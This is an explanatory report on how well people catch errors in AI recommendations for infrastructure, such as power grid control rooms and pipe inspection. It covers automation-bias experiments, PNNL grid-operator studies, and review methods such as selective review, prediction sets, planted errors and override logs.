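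Other recent experiments found lower rates of automation bias. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, then saw an AI system's estimate. In 38 of 560 cases (7%), wrong advice led them to abandon a correct judgment about whether the percentage was above 25%. In another 29 cases, correct advice led them to fix a wrong judgment. Time pressure did not make the harmful changes more common, but it appeared to make the resulting errors larger. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the US military academy at West Point with the general public on an aircraft identification task. Both groups had automation bias rates below 10%, but the experiment could detect only commission errors.

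These percentages can't be compared directly with the two in three wrong instructions that Skitka's students followed. The 7% is a share of all the tissue assessments, including those where the AI was right or agreed with the expert, while the students' figure is a share of only the cases where the aid was wrong. A utility comparing published rates needs to check which cases each rate includes.

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in real clinics that compared the notes of doctors who had a chatbot's help with those of doctors who did not. A statistical classifier could hardly tell the two sets apart. This is good evidence against wholesale copying, but it does not show what the doctors did when the chatbot was wrong. If the chatbot usually reached the same conclusion as a doctor would, copying would be hard to detect.

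The new experiments therefore support the older finding that people miss a system's errors, though the rate varies widely with the task. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) reasonably explain this variation by arguing that catching errors depends on how detectable they are and how able the overseer is to identify them. A defect in code that has passed its test is hard to detect, and so is a lead pipe that every record lists as copper.

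Errors were also much more common in all of these tests than they would be with a good infrastructure model. The AI agent's code had a hidden defect in one task out of three, and the suggestions shown to radiologists were wrong in 12 of 40 cases. With one error in 200 recommendations, each participant would have needed hundreds of tasks to see even a few errors, which makes realistic experiments expensive. If rare errors are harder to catch, as the older research suggests, the published detection rates are probably higher than a reviewer who sees 20 recommendations a day would achieve.

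## Control-room operators in power grids and process plants

Control-room operators train for the job, follow written procedures and often have only minutes to act, so findings about students in simulated cockpits may not apply to them. There is little direct evidence either way. The most detailed experiment on AI advice for grid operators had one participant, and studies of plant operators have rarely tested what happens when the advice is wrong.

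The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission acknowledges that much of its guidance on human factors rests on data from aviation, defence and other fields (NRC, 2022). Only a little of it rests on experiments in a nuclear setting.

Some evidence suggests that operators would do better than the students did. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine studies and none in four others. Five of the nine used online crowdworkers on tasks they had no stake in and knew nothing about. The bias was much weaker or absent when experts did tasks from their own work. But the crowdworkers also had little incentive to check anything, so the comparison doesn't show whether expertise or motivation made the difference.

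### How an operator checks a suggested remedy

A power grid should survive the sudden loss of any single line, transformer or generator. Contingency analysis tests this in advance. Software takes the current state of the grid, removes one piece of equipment, calculates how power would flow without it, and lists every line that would overload and every voltage that would leave its permitted range. It then repeats this for the next piece of equipment. If it finds a problem, the operator has to change the grid so that it could withstand the loss, even though the loss probably won't happen.

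*A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations* (Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues, 2022) works through an example from the US government's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory. The software warns that losing one transmission line would cut the voltage in part of the grid to 0.80 of its normal value. The operations manual gives operators 15 minutes to correct any voltage below 0.92. Below 0.90, it also lets them cut off some customers, known as load shedding, if the voltage might otherwise collapse.

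The operator traces the problem to a large load with no voltage support nearby. There is no capacitor to switch on, so the operator asks the nearest generator to start. The voltage would still be too low and there are no other generators nearby, so the operator sheds load. The operator works out the plan in a simulator and checks that it creates no new problems before carrying it out on the real grid.

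*Reinforcement Learning Based Power Grid Day-Ahead Planning and AI-Assisted Control* (2023) describes an AI assistant that produces a ranked list of actions in under three seconds. The operator can test each action in a simulation before choosing. The simulation step fits existing practice. According to *Towards an AI assistant for power grid operators* (2020), grid operators mostly look for remedies by hand and validate them in a simulator. GridOptions, which offers operators several plans for relieving overloaded lines, is one of the first such assistants in use in a control room, according to *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025).

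Grid operators have an advantage over engineers who review lists of pipes, because a simulator shows the operators what a recommendation would do before they act on it. A bad plan can still pass this test if the simulator and the assistant use the same wrong reading.

### One operator and seven emergencies

Wenskovitch and colleagues tested ACAT, an early prototype that uses a neural network to recommend remedies, in PNNL's replica of a control room. Their one pilot participant was an expert in contingency analysis but had never worked with the test grid. After a training session, he solved seven scenarios both with and without ACAT's recommendations. The researchers measured:

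- *Completion time*, from the start of the problem until he had carried out his plan.
- *Action penalty*, which rises with the amount he changed the grid, for example by altering a generator's output. Such changes cost money, and switching high-voltage equipment can damage it.
- *System penalty*, the total amount by which equipment was outside its operating limits at the end. Zero means he had fixed everything.
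- *Workload*, from a questionnaire and from the variation between his heartbeats, which falls as mental effort rises.
- *Trust*, from a questionnaire after each trial.

The table compares his first attempt without ACAT with his attempt when it was available. The penalties are for the plans he carried out on the simulated live grid.

| Scenario | Seconds, without / with | Action penalty, without / with | System penalty, without / with |
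|---|---|---|---|
| High voltage in the north (easy) | 591 / 0 | 2 / 1 | 113 / 8 |
| High voltage in the west (easy) | 462 / 103 | 77 / 296 | 0 / 0 |
| Lost line, overloads in the west (easy) | 417 / 630 | 568 / 491 | 0 / 0 |
| Lost transformer in the south (medium) | 468 / 918 | 369 / 182 | 0 / 0 |
| Lost line, risk of voltage collapse (medium) | 605 / 721 | 448 / 592 | 0 / 0 |
| Lost transformer in the west (medium) | 289 / 148 | 203 / 370 | 46 / 79 |
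| Possible blackout (hard) | 560 / 746 | 565 / 876 | 1 / 0 |

The researchers' statistical test found no significant effect of ACAT on the participant's time. He was slower with it in four scenarios and faster in three, but in the first scenario he remembered the solution. In the other six, he averaged 544 seconds with ACAT and 467 without it.

Practice also makes the penalties harder to interpret. In the second scenario, his action penalty was nearly four times as high with ACAT, but he got the same penalty when he repeated the scenario without ACAT, so he had probably reused his own plan. The biggest improvement, in the southern transformer scenario, may be partly due to practice, because his penalty there also fell from 369 to 285 when he repeated it without ACAT.

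Testing a plan in a simulator gives little protection if the operator then carries out a different one. The worst system penalty with ACAT occurred after an operator's plan for the western transformer had cleared every violation in the simulator. On the live console, he skipped one of the plan's actions because he was confident it was unnecessary.

In five scenarios he trusted ACAT less than the written procedures on every measure, with averages of 1.7 to 2.3 out of 5 for ACAT and 3.0 to 3.3 for the procedures. Workload questionnaire scores barely differed between the two. His heartbeat data suggested more effort with ACAT in three of the six scenarios with usable data and less in one, with weaker or mixed evidence in the other two.

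He had good reasons to distrust ACAT. It referred to parts of the grid by number, but operators know substations by name. It recommended load shedding too often, and he solved every scenario without shedding load. It also never suggested common remedies such as switching lines. He said interpreting its advice took longer than solving the problem himself, and he avoided using it in many scenarios.

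The table therefore shows the effect of having ACAT available more than the effect of following it. The researchers also didn't sort ACAT's recommendations into right and wrong, so there is no way to calculate *h* or *f*, the shares of wrong and right recommendations that he rejected.

The hard scenario shows why an operator might still want such a tool. The simulator could not calculate a solution, so the operator had only the written procedures and, in one of the two trials, ACAT. He brought the grid entirely within its limits with ACAT and almost entirely without it, but he made larger changes when using ACAT.

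*Human-Centric Contingency Analysis Metrics for Evaluating Operator Performance and Trust* (Anderson, Jefferson and colleagues, 2023) is a later PNNL paper on experiments with the same test grid. It uses a penalty to measure continuous changes to the grid, such as adjustments to generators. A person with the recommender had an equal or lower penalty than the person alone in 57% of scenarios, and a lower penalty than the AI alone in 83%. The 83% suggests that people improved the AI's plans by scaling them down, though a smaller change is better only if it still solves the problem. The percentages match four of seven scenarios and five of six, so they may come from very few trials.

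### An expert who learned a classifier's mistakes

PNNL also tested whether a person could learn to predict when a classifier would be wrong. In *Method for Generating Expert Derived Confidence Scores* (2022), Fallon, Yin and Anderson used a classifier that sorts one-minute grid recordings into generator trips, in which a power plant suddenly disconnects, and other disturbances. They describe it as 85% reliable. It missed eight of the 42 generator trips in its data and raised 28 false alarms, so only 34 of its 62 trip alerts (55%) were correct.

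A former trainer of grid operators studied 62 recordings labelled with the right answer and the classifier's answer. The classifier had got 14 of them wrong, and he could compare these with similar recordings it had got right. He noticed that false alarms often had bumps, spikes or distortion in the signal, but he found no useful pattern in the misses. He then saw another 62 recordings without labels and rated how likely the classifier was to be right about each.

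According to PNNL (2023), an expert who had studied a modest number of a classifier's mistakes gave ratings that predicted its performance much more accurately than its own confidence scores did. This suggests that experts can learn where a model fails from such a sample, but operators seldom get one.

The result is based on one expert's ratings and 14 errors in the second set of recordings, only four of them misses. He gave his ratings in a questionnaire, not during an emergency. The aim was to show operators such ratings so they would know when to doubt the classifier, but the pilot tested only how accurate the ratings were.

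### A formaldehyde plant with and without suggestions

A larger experiment used a simulated plant that makes formaldehyde from methanol. In *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024) report 47 participants in two groups, but the group sizes they give, 23 and 25, add up to 48. Both groups had on-screen procedures and a list of alarms. The larger group also had an AI system that predicted the cause of a fault, gave a short version of the procedure and suggested settings for the controls.

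Each participant faced three scenarios of 15 to 18 minutes: a failed pressure control, a failed nitrogen supply, and a temperature fault that led to a flood of alarms. The researchers recorded response times, alarms, control actions and eye movements. They used questionnaires to measure workload and situation awareness (how well participants understood what was happening in the plant).

The AI group reacted and recovered faster, had fewer alarms and reported less workload. The plant ended up in about the same state in both groups, but the AI group scored lower on overall performance. That score is hard to interpret because the methods section bases it on recovery time, which favoured the AI group, while the results section describes it as a measure of how correctly participants stabilised the plant.

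The paper also contradicts itself on situation awareness, which increased with AI according to the abstract but was lower according to the results. The faster responses are easier to interpret, but they come from an exploratory analysis that averaged the three scenarios.

When many alarms arrived at once, participants with AI had difficulty recovering the plant and following the suggested settings precisely. Abbas and colleagues had expected the system to be particularly useful in this situation.

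Eye tracking showed that participants who had AI support paid more attention to its suggestions than to the procedures during critical alarms. The researchers treated the suggestions as the best available actions and did not plant errors, so the experiment can't show whether participants would have noticed bad advice.

### Nuclear crews and air-traffic controllers

Psychologists expect people with more automation to perform better while it works but worse when it fails. They call this the lumberjack effect, from the saying that the higher the trees, the harder they fall.

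Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested whether more automation makes operators worse at dealing with failures. Licensed nuclear crews carried out procedures in a full-scale simulator with different amounts of computer support. With more automation, the crews handled failures no worse and had better situation awareness.

Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, object that the automation never failed. A valve in the plant would not close, but the computer support kept working. They add that eight crews in each condition may have been too few to reveal a difference, and that the crews' own ratings suggested more automation left them less involved. Their earlier meta-analysis of 18 studies had found the lumberjack effect, but they acknowledge that it lacked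 professional operators in realistic settings.

The objection about the valve is decisive for reviewing recommendations, because the crews had no wrong advice to detect. The experiment is still good evidence that a support system that works correctly need not distract a crew from a fault in the plant.

In simulations, an aid that warned of conflicts between aircraft improved experienced air-traffic controllers' performance and reduced their workload while it was reliable. When it was inaccurate, they were worse at detecting one particular conflict than they were without the aid. Something similar happened to students in the classic complacency experiments, so professional experience does not seem to remove the problem, though one conflict is a narrow basis for estimating its size.

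Operators may also rely on automation they don't trust. *Understanding Is Key*, a study of automation in rail signalling, describes earlier experiments with a simulated pasteurisation plant in which participants turned to unreliable automatic controls when faults made the plant too difficult to run by hand. An overloaded operator may accept a recommendation only because they have no time to do anything else.

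AI4REALNET, a European project on AI for electricity, railways and air traffic, could provide better evidence on all three kinds of operator. Its *Periodic Reporting for period 2*, which covers the year to September 2025, lists 62 performance indicators, 12 test scenarios and protocols for measuring workload and trust, but does not include results from operators.

### Minutes to decide instead of weeks

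A suggestion saves an operator time only if checking it is quick enough. Suppose an operator takes *s* minutes to find a remedy alone and *c* minutes to check a suggested one, and a share *π* of suggestions are usable. Starting with the suggestion takes *c* + (1 − *π*)*s* minutes on average, which is less than *s* only if

*c* < *πs*

The participant in the ACAT study averaged about eight minutes on his first attempts without the tool. If checking a suggestion took three minutes, more than three in eight suggestions would have to be usable for the tool to save time. But he found that interpreting the advice took longer than solving the problem himself, so even perfect recommendations would have slowed him down.

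The deadline also limits how long a check can take. An operator who rejects a suggestion and has to start again needs *c* + *s* in total, the time to check the suggestion plus the time to find a remedy. If the limit is 15 minutes and finding a remedy takes eight, a check longer than seven minutes leaves too little time to recover from bad advice. Operators in that position could reasonably ignore the tool or accept its suggestion without a full check.

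Set procedures give operators something to compare a recommendation with. A suggestion to shed load stands out if the manual lists load shedding as a last resort. But Andersen (2018) points out in *Biased Decision Making in Realistic Extra-Procedural Nuclear Control Room Scenarios* that procedures may not be enough in an emergency with several interacting problems. Recommendations are also hardest to judge in such an emergency.

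Maintenance planners have weeks to decide, so they can usually wait. A planner who leaves a pipe alone this month can dig it up next month, but cannot recover the money spent on a needless excavation. For a grid operator, acting is often easier to undo than waiting. The operator can return a generator to its earlier output, but an overload left alone may spread and cause a blackout. When in doubt, a planner should often inspect first, while an operator may do better to take a reversible step that causes little disruption and keep checking. Load shedding is a poor first step because customers lose power while the operator checks.

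Operators also get faster feedback on part of the decision. They can see almost immediately whether a voltage has recovered, but they rarely learn whether a precaution was necessary.

For now, a utility should assume that its operators will miss some wrong recommendations, as other people do. Their training and simulators may well make them better at catching errors, but nobody has measured by how much.

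### What a convincing study would need

A convincing study would give professional operators some deliberately wrong recommendations, without telling them which ones. Some would propose a harmful action and others would omit a real problem, since people tend to handle these errors differently. A comparison group would solve the same scenarios without advice. No operator would see the same scenario twice, to avoid the effects of practice in the ACAT study.

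The sample would have to be much larger than in any of the grid studies. Suppose a new display raises the share of wrong recommendations that operators catch from 50% to 70%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual significance level, a study would need about 93 wrong recommendations in each group. If each operator saw three, that would take 31 operators per group, or 62 in all. The study would need more operators than this, because decisions by the same operator tend to be similar.

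Errors should also be rare, so an operator will take a long time to see several. At the earlier example's rate of one error every ten working days, seeing three would take about 30 working days. By comparison, the air-traffic simulation in *Mapping the Human Performance Envelope Through Multivariate Information Transfer* lasts 24 minutes, and its automation malfunctions for eight of them.

To test whether operators catch wrong recommendations, researchers would probably need many simulator sessions across several companies, because they can't safely plant wrong advice in a live control room. They should also record what operators look at. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory plans to log how grid operators use their displays during a simulated exercise in critical thinking. In a test with wrong recommendations, such a log could help distinguish operators who never opened the display that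 contradicted the advice from those who saw it and accepted the advice anyway.

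## Ways of organising review so that it catches errors

An organisation can change which cases reviewers see, what they see first and what they learn afterwards. Researchers have tested some of these changes with people, mostly online volunteers. The evidence for others comes from simulation or arithmetic. None of the main tests used engineers who look after infrastructure.

| Method | Main evidence |
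|---|---|
| Send only uncertain cases to reviewers | Simulation |
| Show advice only when it is likely to help | Experiment with 1,096 people |
| Offer several possible answers | Experiments with more than 3,000 people |
| Ask for the reviewer's own judgment first | Experiments with people |
| Explain each recommendation | Experiments with people, with conflicting results |
| Plant known errors | Use in X-ray security screening |
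| Log overrides and audit them | Arithmetic |
| Redesign the reviewer's job | Eight tutors over three months |

### Reviewing only the uncertain cases

Selective review uses two thresholds. The system acts alone on cases above the upper one, leaves alone those below the lower one, and sends the rest to a reviewer. Applied to the 1,000 pipes in the first section's table, thresholds of 0.2 and 0.8 give this result:

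| Score | Pipes | Faulty | Decision | Errors if the reviewer is always right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 or more | 50 | 45 | Crew digs | 5 needless digs |
| 0.2 to 0.8 | 110 | 48 | Engineer decides | None |
| Below 0.2 | 840 | 7 | Pipe stays | 7 misses |

A single threshold of 0.5 would produce 50 errors. Reviewing 11% of the pipes could therefore remove 38 of them.

Selective review also makes it easier for engineers, who make mistakes themselves, to improve on the model. If they reviewed all 1,000 pipes, they would have to be more than 19 times as likely to reject a wrong recommendation as a right one. In the middle band, where 38 of the 110 recommendations are wrong, the ratio only has to exceed 1.9. An engineer who rejects 60% of wrong recommendations and 15% of right ones would cut the total from 50 errors to 38 by reviewing only the middle band, but would raise it to more than 160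 by reviewing every pipe.

Reviewers never see the 12 errors outside the band, because the model made those predictions with high confidence. It may be sensible to accept these errors. At $250 a hole, inspecting the middle band by hydrovac would cost about $720 for each error corrected, while inspecting the 840 low-scoring pipes would cost $30,000 for each faulty one found.

That reasoning fails if the scores stop being calibrated. A broken data link could cause the model to make wrong predictions with high confidence about hundreds of pipes, and no engineer would review those predictions. Allegheny County's screeners could notice their tool's faulty scores because they looked at every report.

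Muric and Minton tested selective review by simulating 10,000 cases with calibrated scores and perfect reviewers. When reviewers saw 20% of the cases, the system's F1 score, which combines the hit rate with the share of faults found, reached about 0.93. Reviewing more cases raised the score by smaller and smaller amounts. For their company's own record-matching software, they calculated an F1 above 0.985 with fewer than 3% of cases reviewed. They had no correct answers to check those records against, so the calculation assumed the model's scores were accurate and could not have revealed mistakes that the model had scored with high confidence.

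### Advice only when it is likely to help

Most systems show a recommendation for every case, including those where the reviewer would do better without it. Noti and Chen (2022), in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, trained a second model to predict when advice would help. Their 1,096 online participants each estimated how likely 50 defendants were to break the terms of their release before trial. After each estimate, the second model determined whether the participant would see an algorithm's estimate, which happened in 37% of cases.

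On a scale where 1 is perfect, participants scored 0.719 without advice, 0.770 when they always saw it and 0.781 when they saw it selectively. The algorithm alone scored about 0.80. Participants who saw advice at random times scored 0.755, so the benefit of selective advice came from its timing and not simply from showing less advice.

Participants were also more likely to follow advice when it was rarer. They adopted the exact advice 74% of the time when it was selective and 31% when it was constant. Even in the group that received advice at random times, those who happened to see less of it followed it more. This helps only if the advice is good, since people may also be more likely to follow wrong advice when it is rare.

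Selective advice reduced false alarms but increased misses. If an estimate above 30% counts as predicting high risk, participants with selective advice wrongly flagged 23% of the defendants who kept to their terms, compared with 38% under constant advice, but missed 51% of those who broke them, compared with 42%. At these rates, constant advice is better when a miss does more than three or four times as much harm as a false alarm, which is common in infrastructure. A lower cut-off might catch some of the missed cases.

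The method also needs a lot of data. Noti and Chen trained the second model on 6,250 human predictions about defendants whose outcomes were known. Few utilities have comparable data. Their engineers might also treat the absence of advice as approval.

### A choice of several answers

A classifier can also offer a *prediction set*, a list of possible answers that is longer when the classifier is less certain. The usual way to build one is conformal prediction. Suppose a classifier gives each pipe a probability of being copper, lead or galvanised steel, and crews have uncovered 99 pipes that it did not train on. To make lists that contain the right material at least 90% of the time:

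1. For each of the 99 pipes, subtract the probability that the classifier gave to the true material from 1. A high result means a bad mistake.
2. Sort the results and take the 90th smallest, since 0.9 × (99 + 1) = 90. Suppose it is 0.85.
3. For each new pipe, list every material with a probability above 1 − 0.85, or 0.15.

A pipe that is 93% likely to be copper gets a list containing only copper. A pipe with probabilities of 55% for copper, 35% for lead and 10% for steel gets a list containing copper and lead. A worse classifier produces longer lists, but they still include the true material 90% of the time on average if the new pipes resemble the 99. Flint's early digs would have been a poor basis for lists covering the whole city because they were concentrated in three neighbourhoods. The rate for lead pipes could also be much lower than the 90% average.

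In *Improving Expert Predictions with Conformal Prediction*, Straitouri, Wang and colleagues (2022) proposed making experts choose from a list of possible answers from a classifier, so that they no longer have to judge when to trust the classifier. A shorter list makes the choice easier but omits the right answer more often, and their method searches for the best balance. They tested it only with simulated experts.

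A later experiment, in *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (2023), had 2,751 people sort photographs into 16 categories. The classifier was right 84.8% of the time, and people working alone were right 76.0% of the time. People who had to choose from a shortlist of categories based on the classifier's output did consistently better than people who could also choose a category outside it.

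That result is a poor guide for an engineer with private information, because the participants had no information beyond what each photograph showed. An engineer who has seen lead in the trench must be able to report it when the list contains only copper. Straitouri and colleagues accept that experts may need to switch such a system off in extreme circumstances. *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025) notes that later research has examined the trade-off between better predictions and harm to experts.

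Lists of suggested answers can help even when people are free to ignore them. In *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024) report a randomised trial with 450 people and three tasks. They compared lists of varying length with lists of exactly three answers, both designed to contain the right answer about equally often. People were more accurate with the varying-length lists in all three tasks. When naming the emotion in an online comment, they were right 59% of the time with varying-length lists and 55% with fixed-length ones.

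The model alone was right about 67% of the emotions, and it also beat people with lists on one of the other tasks. The lists did not consistently save time. When the model was particularly bad at recognising one kind of object, its lists tended to make people worse at recognising that kind too.

If the only answers are "dig" and "don't dig", a prediction set containing both serves the same purpose as the middle band in selective review. Prediction sets are more useful when a technician has to decide which of several faults a machine has.

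### The reviewer's own judgment first

A reviewer who sees the recommendation first may look only for reasons to agree with it. This is easier to detect if reviewers record their own answer before seeing the model's, which the EDPS suggests for tasks that are not urgent. A utility can also use these records to compare its engineers with the model.

Noti and Chen describe an earlier experiment in which people predicted best when they gave an estimate, saw the algorithm's, and could then revise their own. Under this procedure, people's first estimate was better than the algorithm's in 36% of cases, but in about a third of those cases they made it worse after seeing the algorithm's.

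People can also be too reluctant to change their first answer. The emergency clinicians in the earlier experiment usually kept theirs, whether or not the advice was right. The same reluctance may explain why participants in Noti and Chen's experiment accepted little of the constant advice.

First judgments also become less independent over time. Without advice, Noti and Chen's participants gave a risk of zero in 10.5% of their predictions, and these were more accurate than the rest. The algorithm never gave a risk of zero. Participants who saw its estimate after every case almost stopped giving zero, even in their first estimates. An engineer who has worked with a model for years may similarly anticipate its answer.

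A first judgment takes time, so a utility could ask reviewers for one in a randomly chosen 10% of cases. This would produce about 440 comparisons with the model per working year for a reviewer who sees 20 recommendations a day.

### Explanations that persuade too well

Explanations should help reviewers find errors, but they can also make errors more convincing. The EDPS describes an experiment by Jacobs and colleagues (2021) in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for patients in short case histories. The clinicians chose less accurately when a wrong recommendation came with a limited but easily understood explanation. The EDPS also cites Bansal and colleagues (2021) as evidence that explanations can increase over-reliance. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023), by contrast, found that explanations can reduce over-reliance. They also found that people value explanations most when the task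 is hard, the explanation is simple and a reward is at stake.

Explanations can make reviewers' decisions more accurate overall while reducing the number of errors they catch. Suppose 80 of 100 recommendations are right. Without explanations, reviewers accept 80% of the right ones and 50% of the wrong ones. With explanations, they accept 90% and 65%. Correct decisions rise from 74 to 79, but reviewers now accept 13 wrong recommendations instead of 10. If accepting a wrong recommendation does more than about 2.7 times as much harm as rejecting a right one, the explanations increase the total harm.

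Before it adopts explanations, a utility should measure separately how often reviewers accept right recommendations and how often they accept wrong ones. The reanalysis by Berger and colleagues suggests that explanations work better when people later learn the right answer. Explanations are probably most useful when a reviewer can check them. For example, an engineer can compare a displayed repair count with the work orders. A chart that ranks vibration as the most important factor gives the engineer much less to check.

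### Planted errors and random audits

Security screeners are already tested with planted errors. In Threat Image Projection, software adds fictional threats to X-ray images at unpredictable intervals and immediately tells screeners whether they found them. The EDPS recommends this as a model and argues that it keeps people attentive, but gives no detection rates.

A utility could test its reviewers by planting recommendations that it knows to be wrong. If one in 200 recommendations is wrong, a reviewer who sees 20 a day meets about six real errors in 60 working days. Planting one error a day would add 60. If the reviewer caught 36 of the planted errors, the utility could estimate *h*, the share of wrong recommendations rejected, at 60%, give or take about 12 percentage points. Checking would also become more rewarding, since about one recommendation in 20 would be wrong.

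The estimate is useful only if the planted errors resemble real ones. The clinicians who labelled medical notes were less alert where their software was usually right, so some errors should be planted among the kinds of recommendation that are usually right. Others should be omissions, such as a pipe known to be lead that the utility has removed from the list. Reviewers may also become suspicious and reject more correct recommendations, so the utility has to track those rejections too. Somebody must withdraw each planted case before a crew acts on it. Control rooms should run such tests in the simulator.

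Planted errors can also be part of training. The EDPS cites research on process control in which direct experience of a system's failures reduced automation bias.

*Random audits* can reveal errors that nobody planted. A crew inspects a random sample of assets, including some whose recommended repairs the reviewer accepted, some whose repairs the reviewer cancelled and some that the model never flagged. The rate at which reviewers agree with the model cannot replace these inspections, because it does not show whether the model was right. An external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police followed 95% of its recommendations, which could mean either that the system was nearly always right or that officers rarely questioned it.

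The EDPS warns that sampling finds errors only after the decision has taken effect, and can miss groups of cases that the system handles badly. It suggests sampling more heavily where the risk is high or the model's confidence is low. If a utility sampled only low-confidence cases, it would miss the errors the model makes with high confidence, as selective review does, so it should also sample some cases from every range of scores. The samples have to be large, because a random 50 of the 840 low-scoring pipes would have about a two-in-three chance of containing none of the seven faulty ones.

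### What an override log can measure

An override log records the score, the recommendation, the reviewer's decision and reason, and what the organisation later found. Combined with a random audit, it can supply *h* and *f* (the share of right recommendations that the reviewer cancels), the two numbers used in the formula for the value of review.

Suppose a model recommends 1,000 repairs in a year, and engineers accept 850 and cancel 150. The workshop finds that 680 of the accepted machines were faulty and 170 were sound. Technicians then inspect a random 30 of the cancelled machines, at $250 each, and find six faulty and 24 sound. Scaled up to all 150 cancellations, that suggests 30 faulty machines and 120 sound ones. The estimates are:

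- *h* = 120/(120 + 170) = 41% of false alarms caught
- *f* = 30/(30 + 680) = 4.2% of right recommendations wrongly cancelled

The review loses about $350 per recommendation at the earlier prices of $2,000 for a repair, $20,000 for a breakdown and $50 for a review. With thirty inspections, *f* could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 8%, but review loses money across that whole range. Without the audit, the review would look like a success, because the hit rate rises from an estimated 71% on the model's full list to 80% on the accepted repairs.

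The recorded reasons can show which overrides to keep. The same 30 inspections might divide as follows:

| Reason for cancelling | Cancellations | Inspected | Faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part recently replaced | 60 | 12 | 0 |
| Machine sounds fine | 50 | 10 | 4 |
| Workshop full | 40 | 8 | 2 |

At these prices, cancelling makes sense only if the chance of a fault is below 10%. If that were the true rate for machines that "sound fine", technicians who inspected ten would find four or more faulty only about 1% of the time. The utility should probably stop accepting "sounds fine" as a reason without an inspection. Recent replacement looks like a much better reason, but 12 inspections are too few to be sure. It would take 29 with no faults to be 95% confident that the rate is below 10%.

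Each reason also calls for a different change to the model. The utility can add replacement dates to the model's data, so that the score falls automatically. Whether the workshop is full has no bearing on whether a machine is faulty. If the utility recorded those 40 cancellations as sound machines, the next model would rate machines as healthier in busy weeks. Engineers should record their reasons at the time and attach the evidence, because the pilots in the automation-bias experiments remembered cues that had never appeared.

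When a system is trained on overrides, it is safer to add the facts behind an override to the training data than to treat the reviewer's decision as the right answer. In *Designing Closed Human-in-the-loop Deferral Pipelines*, Keswani, Lease and Kenthapadi (2022) analysed systems that learn from the same fallible people who review their uncertain cases. In their example, adapted here to water mains, 80% of reviewers are always right about plastic pipes but guess about iron ones, and the other 20% are the reverse. A reviewer chosen at random is then right about 90% of plastic pipes and 60% of iron ones. Keswani and colleagues prove that training on such answers does not narrow the gap. They propose starting by matching cases to reviewers with the relevant background, and they tested this remedy on datasets.

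### Designing the reviewer's job

Review can also get worse because the job is dull or seems pointless. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, followed eight university tutors who spent three months reviewing students' conversations with an AI learning assistant. Each had to comment on at least five a week. The tutors found the workload manageable but repetitive, and one called it "time-consuming for the wrong reasons". They could not tell whether their comments changed anything.

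In the ninth week, the researchers changed the assistant based on the tutors' comments and gave the tutors new tools. The tutors most valued a filter for choosing conversations and a page for discussing cases with colleagues, but they still doubted that their reviews mattered. The study did not measure whether the tutors caught more errors after these changes. Reviewers who use the filter to choose interesting cases also no longer see a representative sample.

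The tutors also gave contradictory feedback, because nobody had decided how the assistant should behave. Faas and colleagues conclude that an interface can help people discuss a standard but cannot supply one. A utility has the same problem if it hasn't told its engineers whether to cancel a dig when the chance of lead is 30% or only when it is below 10%.

The EDPS proposes, among other measures, a second reviewer who either checks the first one's decision or judges the case separately. The result depends on how their decisions are combined. In the earlier example, one reviewer lost the organisation $380 per recommendation. If an equally good colleague had to confirm each cancellation, and the two made their mistakes independently, review would gain about $59 per recommendation. If both reviewed everything and either could cancel alone, the loss would grow to about $880. Independence is a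 generous assumption, since two engineers who read the same wrong record will probably make the same mistake. In Skitka's experiments, adding a second crew member brought no reliable improvement.

Somebody also has to act on what reviewers find. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight, which corrects individual outputs, from systemic oversight, in which people follow the results over days or weeks and can retrain the model or reorganise the work. The tutors did the reviewing, but the assistant changed only once in three months. A utility could send each engineer a monthly note listing which of their audited cancellations were faulty and which of their reasons led to a change in the model.
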